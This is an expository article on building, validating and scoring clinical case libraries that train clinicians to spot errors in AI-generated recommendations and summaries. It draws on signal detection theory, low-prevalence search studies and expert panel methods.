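Many published reviews skip this step. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the reviewing physician checked whether each recommendation matched its intended status as correct or incorrect, so she knew in advance which ones were supposed to be wrong. The researchers had also checked the diagnoses against a textbook from 2010. A treatment that had become outdated since then could have passed both checks, although the vignettes described common conditions, which limits the risk.

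Panel members should not know whether the case writer thinks the output is wrong. It matters less whether they know that an AI wrote it. Learners will know this too, so hiding it from the panel would gain little. The two neonatologists who rated advice for *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* knew, as did the 23 experts who rated nursing notes for *Development and validation of the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET)*, which lists this knowledge as a possible source of bias.

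*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes a well-blinded panel. A radiologist and two radiology residents graded 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis without seeing the existing labels, the AI's predictions or one another's grades. The researchers mixed in ten more X-rays chosen to include borderline knees, so the graders would not assume every knee was plainly healthy or plainly arthritic. A case panel can borrow this idea by including a few cases where the right decision is to wait or ask for more information.

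When experts solve a case, they also find out whether it contains enough information. In *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, students questioned an AI that played patients with depression, and some reached the wrong assessment because the AI's instructions were ambiguous. The researchers then gave three more experts the same chat information as the students, to see whether they could identify the severity of the depression and the risk of suicide. This is the right test, but the researchers ran it only after the students had taken the cases.

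### From separate ratings to one decision

The simplest arrangement uses two raters who work independently and a third who settles disagreements, as in the newborn study. It takes little expert time and suits questions with a clear answer, such as whether warfarin is on the medication list. But the third rater never reviews a case on which the first two agree, even if both are wrong. The third rater should solve the case before reading the other two opinions, because otherwise the task becomes choosing between two arguments.

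Discussion can bring out facts that only one member knows. The two physicians who reviewed the vignettes for *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* resolved their disagreements through discussion, and fewer than 3% of the vignettes needed even minor wording changes. But in a meeting, a junior pharmacist may defer to a senior consultant while still disagreeing, and the record will show agreement.

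The Delphi method is meant to prevent this. Members rate each case alone, an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the ratings, and members then rate the case again. A common variant, the RAND/UCLA method, adds a discussion between the rounds. According to *One consensual depression diagnosis tool to serve many countries*, the anonymous rounds limit a leader's influence, and the meeting lets members explain their ratings face to face. The German panel used three rounds of this kind.

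Ratings tend to move closer together over the rounds, which may be because members learned something, such as an interaction they had forgotten, or because they moved towards the majority. The organiser should therefore keep the first-round ratings, the only ones members made independently, and ask anyone who changes a rating to give a reason. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting this kind of work, likewise describes consensus meetings at which participants' reasons for not approving an item are recorded.

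Whatever the method, the panel should look up the facts behind any specific safety objection before it counts the votes, even if only one member objects. If five doctors approve the warfarin case and the pharmacist says that the suggested alternative is unsafe at the patient's level of kidney function, the pharmacist may be the only one who checked.

A full Delphi process for every case would take too much time for most case libraries. Two independent solvers and a third rater could handle the factual judgements, and a larger panel could rate importance and realism, where opinions reasonably differ.

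### The content validity index

The organiser can summarise a panel's ratings of a case with the item content validity index, which questionnaire designers often use. Each expert rates an item's relevance from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant), and the index is the share of experts who give it 3 or 4. For a training case, the experts would rate how relevant the case is to its learning goal.

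Suppose that six people rate the warfarin case and five of them give it 3 or 4. The index is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Some of that agreement could be luck, so *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) adds a correction. *Development and validation of a skin health knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors questionnaire* sets out the formula, in which N is the number of experts and A is the number who rate the item as relevant:

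Pc = N! ÷ (A! × (N − A)!) × 0.5^N

κ* = (index − Pc) ÷ (1 − Pc)

Pc is the probability that exactly A experts would choose "relevant" if each decided by coin toss. Five out of six experts can do so in six ways, each with a probability of 1 in 64, so Pc is 6 ÷ 64, or about 0.094. The corrected value is (0.833 − 0.094) ÷ (1 − 0.094), which is about 0.82.

| Experts giving 3 or 4, out of six | Index | Pc | Corrected value (κ*) |
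|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.094 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.234 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

The 2007 paper suggests that an index of 0.78 or higher, from three or more experts, is evidence of good content validity. With three or four experts, all must agree, since three out of four is only 0.75. Panels of five to eight can pass an item with one dissenter. The correction for chance agreement is of limited use in small panels because a unanimous panel always gets a corrected value of 1.00, even though three people tossing coins would all choose "relevant" one time in eight.

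Researchers can combine the results for a whole set either by averaging the item indexes or by taking the share of items that every expert rated as relevant. *The content validity index* (2006) found that they often did not say which method they had used. If eight cases out of ten have an index of 1.00 and two have 0.83, the average is 0.97 but the share with full agreement is only 0.80. Neither figure is much use to a case library, because learners take cases one at a time and a good average can hide a bad case.

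A high index can also reflect generous raters. In *An external peer review instrument for Korean Medicine clinical practice guideline drafts*, all 117 items passed with an index of at least 0.80, and 93 of them scored 1.00. Yet Kendall's W was only 0.196, on a scale from 0 (raters don't agree at all on the order of the items) to 1 (they agree completely). Both results can occur together because when nearly every rating is near the top of the scale, there is little order to agree on. The index then can't show which items are the weakest.

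More importantly, experts can rate an item as relevant even when the case contains a mistake. Six experts could all agree that checking for drug interactions is highly relevant while the reference answer names an unsafe alternative. The index also doesn't show whether the AI output is wrong or whether learners can find the error. A partial remedy is to calculate a separate index for each judgement, as *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility* did for four attributes of a dementia assessment tool. This works well for importance and realism, which are matters of degree, but it is better to check the reference answer by having people solve the case independently.

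### When clinicians disagree with the answer key

Even exam questions with an official answer can be hard to use. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains several sets of flawed AI answers with expert notes on the errors, so that researchers can test ways of supervising AI. The medical set uses 319 questions from MedQA, a bank of five-option exam questions. According to the official key, a January 2024 version of GPT-4 had answered 255 of them wrongly and 64 correctly. Recchia and colleagues chose this mix so that the model would do no better than chance.

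Two clinicians answered each question. One was an international medical resident who answered all 319, and the other was one of nine doctors, mostly general practitioners in the UK. They saw the model's long answer but not the answer key, and they could search the internet. Each gave their own answer and explained what was wrong with the model's reasoning. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question.

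Clinician 1 agreed with the key on 52.0% of the questions, and the others agreed on 50.7% to 58.8%. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues based their main results on the other 222 questions and labelled these 97 unreliable. They suggest that the 97 questions may have been too hard, that the key may have been wrong, or that doctors trained in British practice may have disagreed with a key written for the United States.

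The way the set was built makes errors in the key more likely than usual. In a hypothetical bank of 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 20, and a model gets 10% of the other 980 wrong. The model disagrees with the key on those 98 questions and on most of the 20 with a wrong key, say 18, because its answers there are often correct. A researcher who collects every disagreement then has 116 apparent AI errors, and about 16% of them are errors in the key, compared with 2% in the whole bank. Anyone who collects errors by comparing a model with an answer key will face the same problem.

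The published counts fit this explanation. The 222 reliable questions include 62 of the 64 that the model had answered correctly, but only 160 of the 255 that it had answered wrongly. More than a third of the potential adversarial cases therefore failed the check, while almost none of the potential controls did. A library that starts with equal numbers of both could end up with too many controls, so the writer should draft extra adversarial cases.

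The same pattern could also arise because the clinicians could see the model's answer. Clinician 1 chose the same answer as the model on about 201 of the 319 questions. The answer key marks the model correct on only 64, so Clinician 1 agreed with it on at least about 137 questions that the key marks wrong. Some of these agreements may reflect errors in the key, and others may reflect automation bias, even though the clinician's job was to find flaws.

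Halfway through, before the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of this set right. Clinician 1's agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The other clinicians' rates hardly changed. Clinician 1's shift may be a sign that the model's answers had been misleading, but the later questions may also have been easier, or Clinician 1 may have improved with practice. It would have been much easier to tell if the clinicians had answered before seeing the model's response.

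Recchia and colleagues also had two reviewers check AI arguments about surgical questions one sentence at a time. Both found a flaw in 598 sentences, neither did in 1,306, and they disagreed on 479, or about a fifth. Three other clinicians then checked a sample of 168 sentences on which the first two had agreed, and their majority view matched the earlier verdict on 91.1% of them. This supports using two reviewers, because where two clinicians agree, a new group will usually agree with them.

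### Which cases need a full panel

A panel's time is limited, so a library needs a rule for deciding which cases get the most attention. *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human-LLM Hybrid Pipeline* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule based on an AI model's failures. The researchers started with 3,621 questions from a Chinese medical exam set and had DeepSeek-R1 write explanations and new questions, bringing the total to about 36,000. After a human reviewer had checked each question and answer, DeepSeek-R1 tried the question again. If it failed five times, the question went to an expert panel.

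About 6.4% of the questions, 1,991 in all, reached the panel. At least two licensed experts independently scored each one from 0 to 2 on five points:

- medical correctness
- structure of the reasoning
- sufficiency of the information
- clarity of the terms
- clinical usefulness

Questions without a consensus were removed or replaced. The paper reports 34,062 questions confirmed as correct and 32,071 finished explanations, a difference of exactly 1,991. The questions sent to the panel therefore seem to have been left out of the final set, although the paper doesn't say so.

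The rule is efficient but can miss errors. DeepSeek-R1 had supplied the first answers to the new questions, so if it made a mistake that the human reviewer missed and then repeated it, the question would pass. The experts on the panel also saw the model's earlier answers, so they did not judge the question afresh.

A model's failure is a misleading signal for adversarial cases, because the writer chose them for making a model fail. Human failures are a better trigger for full panel review. A case could go to the full panel if either of two independent solvers reaches a different decision from the reference answer, or marks as wrong something in the AI output that the writer thought was correct. Cases with an error that could kill a patient, such as daily methotrexate, should go to the full panel regardless.

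### Should disputed cases be dropped?

The writer can resolve some disputes once the panel finds the cause. If members disagree because the record lacks a blood result, the writer can add it. If they follow different national guidelines, the writer can specify which one applies. In the warfarin case, the writer can settle any dispute about the length of the antibiotic course by shortening the course to three days in every version.

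When competent clinicians still disagree after that, the case shouldn't count towards anyone's score. Otherwise, a learner would lose marks for an answer that half the panel accepts. Worse, the measured rate of missed errors would depend on which half wrote the answer key.

The knee study shows how large this effect can be. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students label the 50 X-rays with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the images' public labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI help. But the expert panel graded 23 of the images as doubtful, between healthy and arthritic. On the 27 clear images, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a change that was not statistically significant. Whether the students seemed to rely too much on the AI also depended on how the researchers treated the doubtful images.

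This doesn't prove that the panel was right and the public labels were wrong. Before discussion, the three readers agreed only modestly on whether a knee was arthritic, with a kappa of 0.381 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also graded the knees more severely overall than the original readers had. And because they settled disagreements by discussion without a fixed rule, two images with identical sets of first ratings could end up with different grades.

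Dropping the doubtful images left an unbalanced set. Of the 27 that remained, 21 were arthritic, so a person who answered "arthritic" every time would have scored 77.8%. A case library can become unbalanced in the same way, so its designers need to recheck the balance between adversarial and control cases after every round of deletions. If a library had no disputed cases, clinicians would also get the impression that AI output is always clearly right or clearly wrong, which is not what they find at work.

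Disputed cases can still be useful in teaching if the teacher presents them as disputed. A teacher could show learners the AI output, let them decide, and then reveal how the panel split and why. Script concordance tests, which the guide for medical teachers covers, use expert disagreement in a similar way for assessment. Learners are given a possible diagnosis and then a new finding, and judge how much more or less likely the finding makes the diagnosis. Several answers can be defensible, and the tests usually give credit according to how many experts chose each one. Another option is to keep a case but label it, as Recchia and colleagues did with two surgical questions where the best answer wasn't among the options, so that other researchers could decide whether to use them.

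### Trying the cases on learners

A pilot test shows how learners actually respond to a case, which a panel can only predict. The first thing to measure is difficulty, the share of learners who judge the output correctly. If 40 learners try the apixaban case and 22 catch the omission, its difficulty is 0.55. This group will learn little from a case that almost everyone gets right. If almost everyone gets it wrong, the evidence may be too well hidden, the learners may lack the medical knowledge, or the reference answer may be wrong.

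The pilot can also test the writer's grades of difficulty. *EduPanel* (2026), a study outside medicine, asked experts to check AI ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Clinical errors have no simple scale like this, but if learners catch the "hard" version of a case more often than the "easy" one, something in the hard version is giving the answer away.

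Discrimination measures whether stronger learners do better on a case than weaker ones. The organiser ranks the 40 learners by their results on the rest of the set and compares the top ten with the bottom ten. If eight of the top ten and three of the bottom ten catch the missing apixaban, the discrimination is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is good. The ranking has to include control cases, or learners who reject everything will rank highest.

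Negative discrimination is a warning that the panel may have missed something. If the strongest learners keep rejecting a control case that weaker learners accept, they may have noticed a real flaw. The organiser should ask them why before deciding that they were wrong. With only 40 learners, a single person in the top ten changes the result by 0.1, so these figures are precise enough to find a faulty case but not to rank good ones.

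*Current Concepts in Validity and Reliability for Psychometric Instruments* (2006) explains that scores must be reliable, meaning consistent, to support a valid interpretation, but that reliability alone is not enough. The evidence for validity should come from several sources. For these cases, one source is what learners do before they answer. Software can record whether they opened the family doctor's letter, and a few learners can describe their thinking aloud. Another source is whether people who should be good at the task, such as pharmacists looking for drug interactions, score well on it.

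The form of the answer also affects what a score means. The experts in the teaching-video study gave planted errors lower marks for agreement than correct ratings, so they often sensed a problem. Yet they changed their own ratings 21% of the time after a planted error and 17% after a correct AI rating. A learner could likewise express doubt about a summary and still let the operation go ahead, which would go undetected in a case whose only question is "Do you trust this summary?"

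Learners can also reject a wrong output for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues measured how well one clinician could check the model's answers to the reliable exam questions. The clinician recognised 92% of the correct answers and 44% of the wrong ones. For 125 wrong answers, the researchers also used a language model to compare the clinician's account of the error with the reference account. It found a match in only 34%. A training case should therefore ask learners to name the error and point to the evidence for it, and the pilot should count how many can do both.

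## How many cases should contain an error, and how is detection scored?

After a panel has approved the cases, the course designer has to decide how many in each set should contain an error. The proportion affects what learners come to expect of AI output. It also affects their scores, so two equally skilled groups can get very different marks if one takes a set with more errors.

Control cases stop learners from getting full marks by rejecting everything. But learners who see an error in every second case may expect the same error rate at work, where a tool worth using should be wrong far less often.

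The error rate in clinical practice depends on the tool and on what counts as one output. In the AI-written notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination, but up to 19% of notes contained one that could have affected care. A hospital can audit its own tool to estimate its error rate.

### Why people miss rare errors

Most of the evidence on rare errors comes from research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. Laboratory experiments usually put a target in half of the images. Radiologists can expect only three or four cancers in every 1,000 screening mammograms, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage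 search in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists who had agreed to take part. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. They wrongly flagged 20% of the cancer-free mammograms in the clinic and 27% in the session, but this difference was not statistically significant.

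The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient is real. But radiologists may also look harder when they know researchers are testing them, which could explain part of the gap.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding with a larger body of experiments, pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller in professional searchers than in novices. Its size is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

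None of these experiments tested whether people miss AI errors because the errors are rare, but research on automation suggests that they do. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable. Even with an unreliable system, they detected fewer problems than people who did the task by hand.

### What the practice mix teaches

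The proportion of abnormal images in a practice set also changes how learners read new images afterwards. In *Chest X-ray evaluation training* (van Geel, Kok and colleagues, 2019), 103 third-year medical students practised on 20 chest X-rays, with feedback after each one. Some students practised on a set in which 30% of the films were normal, and others on a set in which 70% were. Everyone then took the same test of 20 new films, 60% of them normal. The percentages below combine students who watched a teaching video before practising with those who watched it afterwards.

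| Practice set | Abnormal test films recognised | Normal test films recognised | Correct diagnoses on abnormal test films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% normal | 97% | 56% | 53% |
| 70% normal | 89% | 70% | 51% |

Students who had practised on mostly abnormal films found more abnormalities but also saw more that weren't there. They were not significantly better at naming the disease. If the same applies to AI errors, clinicians who practise on mostly wrong outputs would catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. The students were tested minutes after training, so the tendency may fade. van Geel and colleagues suggest considering this trade-off when matching training to future practice.

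A practice set can have a higher error rate than the clinic, because a learner who meets one error in 20 cases gets little practice at catching errors. Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, cite earlier work in which the best mix for practice was 50% to 70% abnormal. They also had students and doctors classify children's ankle X-rays and found that some normal films were among the hardest. Control cases, in which the AI output is correct, should likewise vary in difficulty so that learners practise accepting correct outputs that look odd.

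A test with a high proportion of errors can overstate how well people detect them. In *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, Hardy, Flintham and colleagues (2016) gave 18 radiographers two sets of X-rays each: a standard academic set with many abnormal films, and a set that reflected a local hospital's workload. The radiographers recognised 87.1% of the abnormal films in the academic sets and 78.5% in the workload sets. However, the sets contained different films, so some of the gap may come from easier abnormalities in the academic sets.

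### Separating detection from suspicion

Two rates are enough to describe how a learner handled a set: the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the learner rejected. Signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into separate measures of skill and caution:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

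c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A learner who rejects wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means the learner tends to accept outputs, and a negative c means the learner tends to reject them. Berger and colleagues use the opposite sign for c, so comparing studies requires checking how each one defines it.

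| Invented learner | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Trusting | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The discerning and suspicious learners would get the same mark on a test that contained only wrong outputs. The suspicious learner is slightly worse than the trusting one at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

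The same formulas apply to the mammography results if finding a cancer counts as a catch. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.37 and a c of 0.16 in the clinic, and a d′ of 1.79 and a c of −0.28 in the session where half the films showed cancer. The radiologists were more willing to flag a film in the session. They may also have been better at telling which films showed cancer, which would fit with their trying harder, but the false-positive rates are too uncertain to confirm this.

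A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z value. A common fix, which Caruso and colleagues used, replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases used to calculate the rate. A learner who rejects all ten wrong outputs and all ten correct ones therefore gets a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 95%, which give a d′ of 0 and a c of about −1.64.

Scores from short sets are imprecise. A learner who rejects seven of ten wrong outputs and two of ten correct ones has a d′ of 1.37. Catching one more wrong output would raise it to 1.68. Twenty cases per person may be enough to compare large groups, but not to decide which of two learners is better.

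A low d′ doesn't show why a learner failed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, lists poor screen design, too little time and lack of training among the reasons people may miss a problem. A learner who never found the family doctor's letter needs different help from one who read it but did not recognise apixaban as an anticoagulant.

### General practice trainees and GPT-4o

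*Integrating AI into clinical education* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test of this kind in medical trainees. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer 386 questions from a Chinese general practice exam and explain its answers. There were 300 single-choice questions and 86 questions belonging to 18 clinical cases. Two senior general practitioners checked each response, and a third settled disagreements.

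GPT-4o chose the wrong answer to 74 questions and gave a flawed explanation for 13 of its 312 correct answers, for a total of 87 hallucinations. By those counts, 77.5% of the responses were sound, although the article gives 80.1% as the accuracy after expert checking. On the clinical cases, the experts accepted only 44.2% of the responses.

General practice trainees at four Chinese hospitals then judged a set of responses, half of them right and half wrong. They worked in supervised groups so they couldn't look anything up, and marked each one "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". The analysis covers 137 trainees with an average age of 26. About a third had never used AI.

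Zhou and colleagues count accepting a correct response as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. They report a median hit rate of 86% and a median false-alarm rate of 74%. Since the trainees accepted 74% of the wrong responses, their catch rate was 26%. They accepted 86% of the correct ones, so the false-alarm rate, as defined above, was 14%. The two measures follow from these medians:

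d′ = z(0.26) − z(0.14) = −0.64 − (−1.08) = 0.44

c = −½ × (−0.64 − 1.08) = 0.86

The article reports a mean d′ of 0.39, while the median rates give 0.44. A small difference is normal, because the average of many people's d′ values need not equal the d′ of the median rates. Both figures indicate poor discrimination. A person with a d′ of 0.44 who saw one right and one wrong response side by side would pick out the wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

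The trainees also accepted most of what they saw, right or wrong. But the London students who judged GPT-3.5's exam answers recognised wrong answers more often than correct ones.

The researchers treated each judgement as either acceptance or rejection, but did not explain how they counted "uncertain" responses. If these counted as rejections, the 26% includes trainees who had doubts but did not identify an error. The researchers also excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers". This could mean that the trainees judged everything correctly or that they marked everything "correct", and the two exclusions would bias the results in opposite directions.

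Trainees who often used AI were more likely to apply a neutral or strict standard. The analysis predicted how strict they were, not their d′, so it doesn't show that they were better at finding errors. Only 8% of the trainees were frequent users, so the estimate depends on about 11 people.

Plain accuracy can also mislead when the proportion of wrong outputs varies. As the questions called for more clinical judgement, the trainees' accuracy fell while their d′ rose. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the different formulas, but the two measures normally rise and fall together when half of the outputs are wrong. A likelier explanation is that the proportion of wrong responses shown to trainees varied with the type of question. At the most demanding level, 69.6% of GPT-4o's responses were hallucinations, compared with 10.7% to 22.9% at the other levels, so there were relatively few sound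 responses to show. A person who catches 26% of errors and wrongly flags 14% of sound outputs judges 80% of outputs correctly if one in ten is wrong, but only 44% if seven in ten are wrong.

The trainees' figures also show why a higher catch rate after a course is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a course made the median trainee as ready to reject as to accept, so that c fell to 0, but left d′ at 0.44. The catch rate would rise from 26% to 59%, and the false-alarm rate from 14% to 41%. On a test with only wrong outputs, the course would look very successful, although the trainee had become no better at telling right from wrong.

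### How often is a rejection right?

The chance that a clinician is right to reject an output depends heavily on how common errors are. The table applies the trainees' median rates to 1,000 outputs.

| | Half of outputs wrong | 5% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 130 | 13 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 70 | 133 |
| Share of rejected outputs that are wrong | 65% | 9% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 370 | 37 |

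If a clinician's skill and caution stay the same, about two in three rejections are justified when half of the outputs are wrong, but only about one in eleven when 5% are wrong. This calculation assumes that the clinician rejects the same share of wrong outputs and the same share of correct outputs at both error rates. If AI errors behave like rare targets in visual search, both shares would fall as errors became rarer.

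By the same arithmetic, if 5% of outputs were wrong and clinicians became more suspicious, moving from a c of 0.86 to 0, they would catch 29 errors instead of 13 but reject 393 correct outputs instead of 133. That is about 16 more needless rejections for each extra error caught. This may be acceptable if a rejection means a quick look at the medication list and the error could kill, but it would be far too many if each rejection cancelled an operation.

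A neutral c is therefore not always the right target. In the model Berger and colleagues use, leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and leaning towards rejection can help when the person is more accurate. But accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a hospital also has to consider the harm each kind of mistake could do.

### Choosing a mix and an order

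A reasonable plan for practice is to start with sets in which about half of the outputs are wrong, then move to sets in which errors are less common. This is a judgement based on the X-ray studies, which did not test AI errors. Teachers should tell learners that the early sets contain far more errors than they will meet at work. They should also vary the number of errors between sets, so that learners can't stop looking once they have found the expected number.

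Designers can change how often people see errors without changing how often errors occur in their actual work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) makes this point about people who label rare abnormal blood cells. A short burst of frequent errors might serve as a refresher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports experiments on seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Such a refresher could lead clinicians to flag more AI output as wrong without making them better at telling errors from correct output.

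A test may need a different mix of cases from training. To estimate reasonably well how often a clinician catches wrong outputs and how often they flag correct ones, the quickest mix is equal numbers of each, say 20 wrong and 20 correct. But this mix can't show how many errors the clinician would catch when errors are rare. A test with 5% wrong outputs would need 400 cases to include 20 errors, which would take more than 33 hours at five minutes each.

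A hospital could instead spread the test over months of ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. They gave the inserted cases fictitious names and numbers, blocked them from official reports, and revealed that a case was a test only if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. A hospital could insert invented patients with faulty AI summaries in the same way, with the clinicians' consent. It should never put an error into a real patient's summary.

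In the visual search studies, feedback after every image increased the shift caused by rare targets. Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant confirmation that nothing was there strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing. In a test, it is safer to hold back all feedback until the end, so that learners don't work out the error rate along the way. Feedback is harder to time in practice sessions, because learners need to find out what they missed while they still remember the case.

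The order of cases can distort results even when the mix is right. The mammography experiment that began with ten correct suggestions gave radiologists a reason to trust the AI before it made any mistakes. An obvious failure can have the opposite effect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small and come from outside medicine, but they are a good reason to randomise the order of cases for each learner.

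### Which outcome should count?

Many of the experiments described earlier recorded the final diagnosis rather than error detection, and some recorded participants' confidence. These measures can give different results for the same learner, as the case of the man awaiting bowel surgery shows.

| Measure | A good result in the surgical case | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rejects the summary and names the missing apixaban | The learner may notice the omission but not act on it |
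| Correct diagnosis or answer | Lists all his regular medicines | A learner who ignored the AI completely could also get it right |
| Final decision | Changes the plan for the operation | The learner may have postponed surgery for another reason |
| Confidence | Is sure when right and unsure when wrong | A confident learner may be wrong |

*EduPanel*, the study in which experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, measured detection and the final decision separately. The 12 experts had teaching experience but were not clinicians. They scored each video on their own, then saw the AI's scores and rated their agreement with each one on a five-point scale. The analysis covers 26 planted errors.

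If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. The five-point scale also provides a measure that does not depend on which ratings count as rejections. In a randomly chosen pair of one planted error and one correct score, the planted error had a 77% chance of having received the lower agreement rating. Case designers could use a similar scale instead of an "uncertain" button.

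The experts often spotted an error without revising their own score, and they revised almost as often after correct AI scores as after planted errors. If detection had been measured only by revisions, the experts would have seemed hardly able to tell planted errors from correct scores.

However, keeping the original score was often the right response, because the expert's own score was already sound. Of the revisions that followed a planted error, 17% moved towards the error and away from the reference score, or about 11 of 312 ratings. The planted errors therefore did little damage, even though the experts failed to flag more than half of them. A clinician who starts from an AI-drafted note usually has no first answer to return to, so an unnoticed omission can go straight into the plan.

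When learners can answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can also measure how the advice changed their answer, as in the melanoma study. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this method can't measure reliance when the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. Asking learners to accept or reject each output gives a usable result for every case.

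Confidence ratings are a useful supplement to detection scores. If learners are 90% sure on average but right 55% of the time, they are overconfident by 35 percentage points and may not check when they should. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants were often highly confident after missing a hidden defect, and seeing the results of one round did not correct their confidence in the next. Learners should rate their confidence before they see the answer, because afterward they may misremember how sure they were.

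For most training studies, the best main outcome is whether the learner detects and names the error. Researchers should also record the learner's final decision on the same case. They should publish the catch rate and the false-alarm rate as well as d′ and c, so that readers can work out what the results would mean at a different error rate. They should also report a separate catch rate for errors that could cause serious harm, because d′ gives the same weight to missing a minor error as to missing a methotrexate dose wrongly scheduled daily instead of weekly.

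## How are case libraries used in teaching?

Teachers can use approved cases in a seminar, a simulation or an online course. In a full session, learners hear what to expect, commit to an answer, see the AI output, check it against a source and make a final decision. The teacher then reveals whether the output was wrong and leads a debriefing, a guided discussion of how the learners reasoned. This sequence combines steps that different teachers have used or proposed, and none of the courses described below includes all of them.

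### A session with the warfarin case

The session opens with a briefing in which the teacher says that some of the AI outputs are wrong and some are correct, but not how many of each. Learners also need to know which references they may open and whether anyone will record their results.

A warning that AI makes mistakes may have little effect by itself. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings did not meaningfully change how medical students responded to feedback attributed to ChatGPT. Those students already gave the feedback little weight, so a warning could have reduced its influence only slightly. But students in Lyell's prescribing experiment followed wrong alerts despite a warning.

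Learners next read the record of the woman with the urinary infection and write down what they would prescribe before they see the AI's recommendation. From their answers, the teacher can tell which learners didn't know that the antibiotic interacts with warfarin and which knew but deferred to the AI. Choy, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, describe a Harvard workshop that let students compare working with and without this step. The students reasoned through one clinical case alone and then consulted a language model. In the next case, they consulted the model first and added their own thoughts afterwards.

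A drafted note needs a different first step, because the learner has no diagnosis to commit to. Before opening the summary of the man awaiting bowel surgery, learners could list what a summary like this must cover, including anticoagulants and allergies. A learner who has just written "anticoagulants" has a reason to ask why the summary mentions none. Few clinicians will write such a list at work, so later cases should omit this step.

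Learners then check the AI's output. Feigerlova (2026) proposes a checklist for this, called VERIFY, in *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education*. Students check whether the output matches guidelines, contains errors, fits the patient, leaves anything out or shows bias, and then accept, modify or reject it. The antibiotic in the warfarin case could pass the guidelines check because doctors commonly use it for urinary infections. Learners should catch the error when they check whether the drug fits the patient, provided they look at the medication list.

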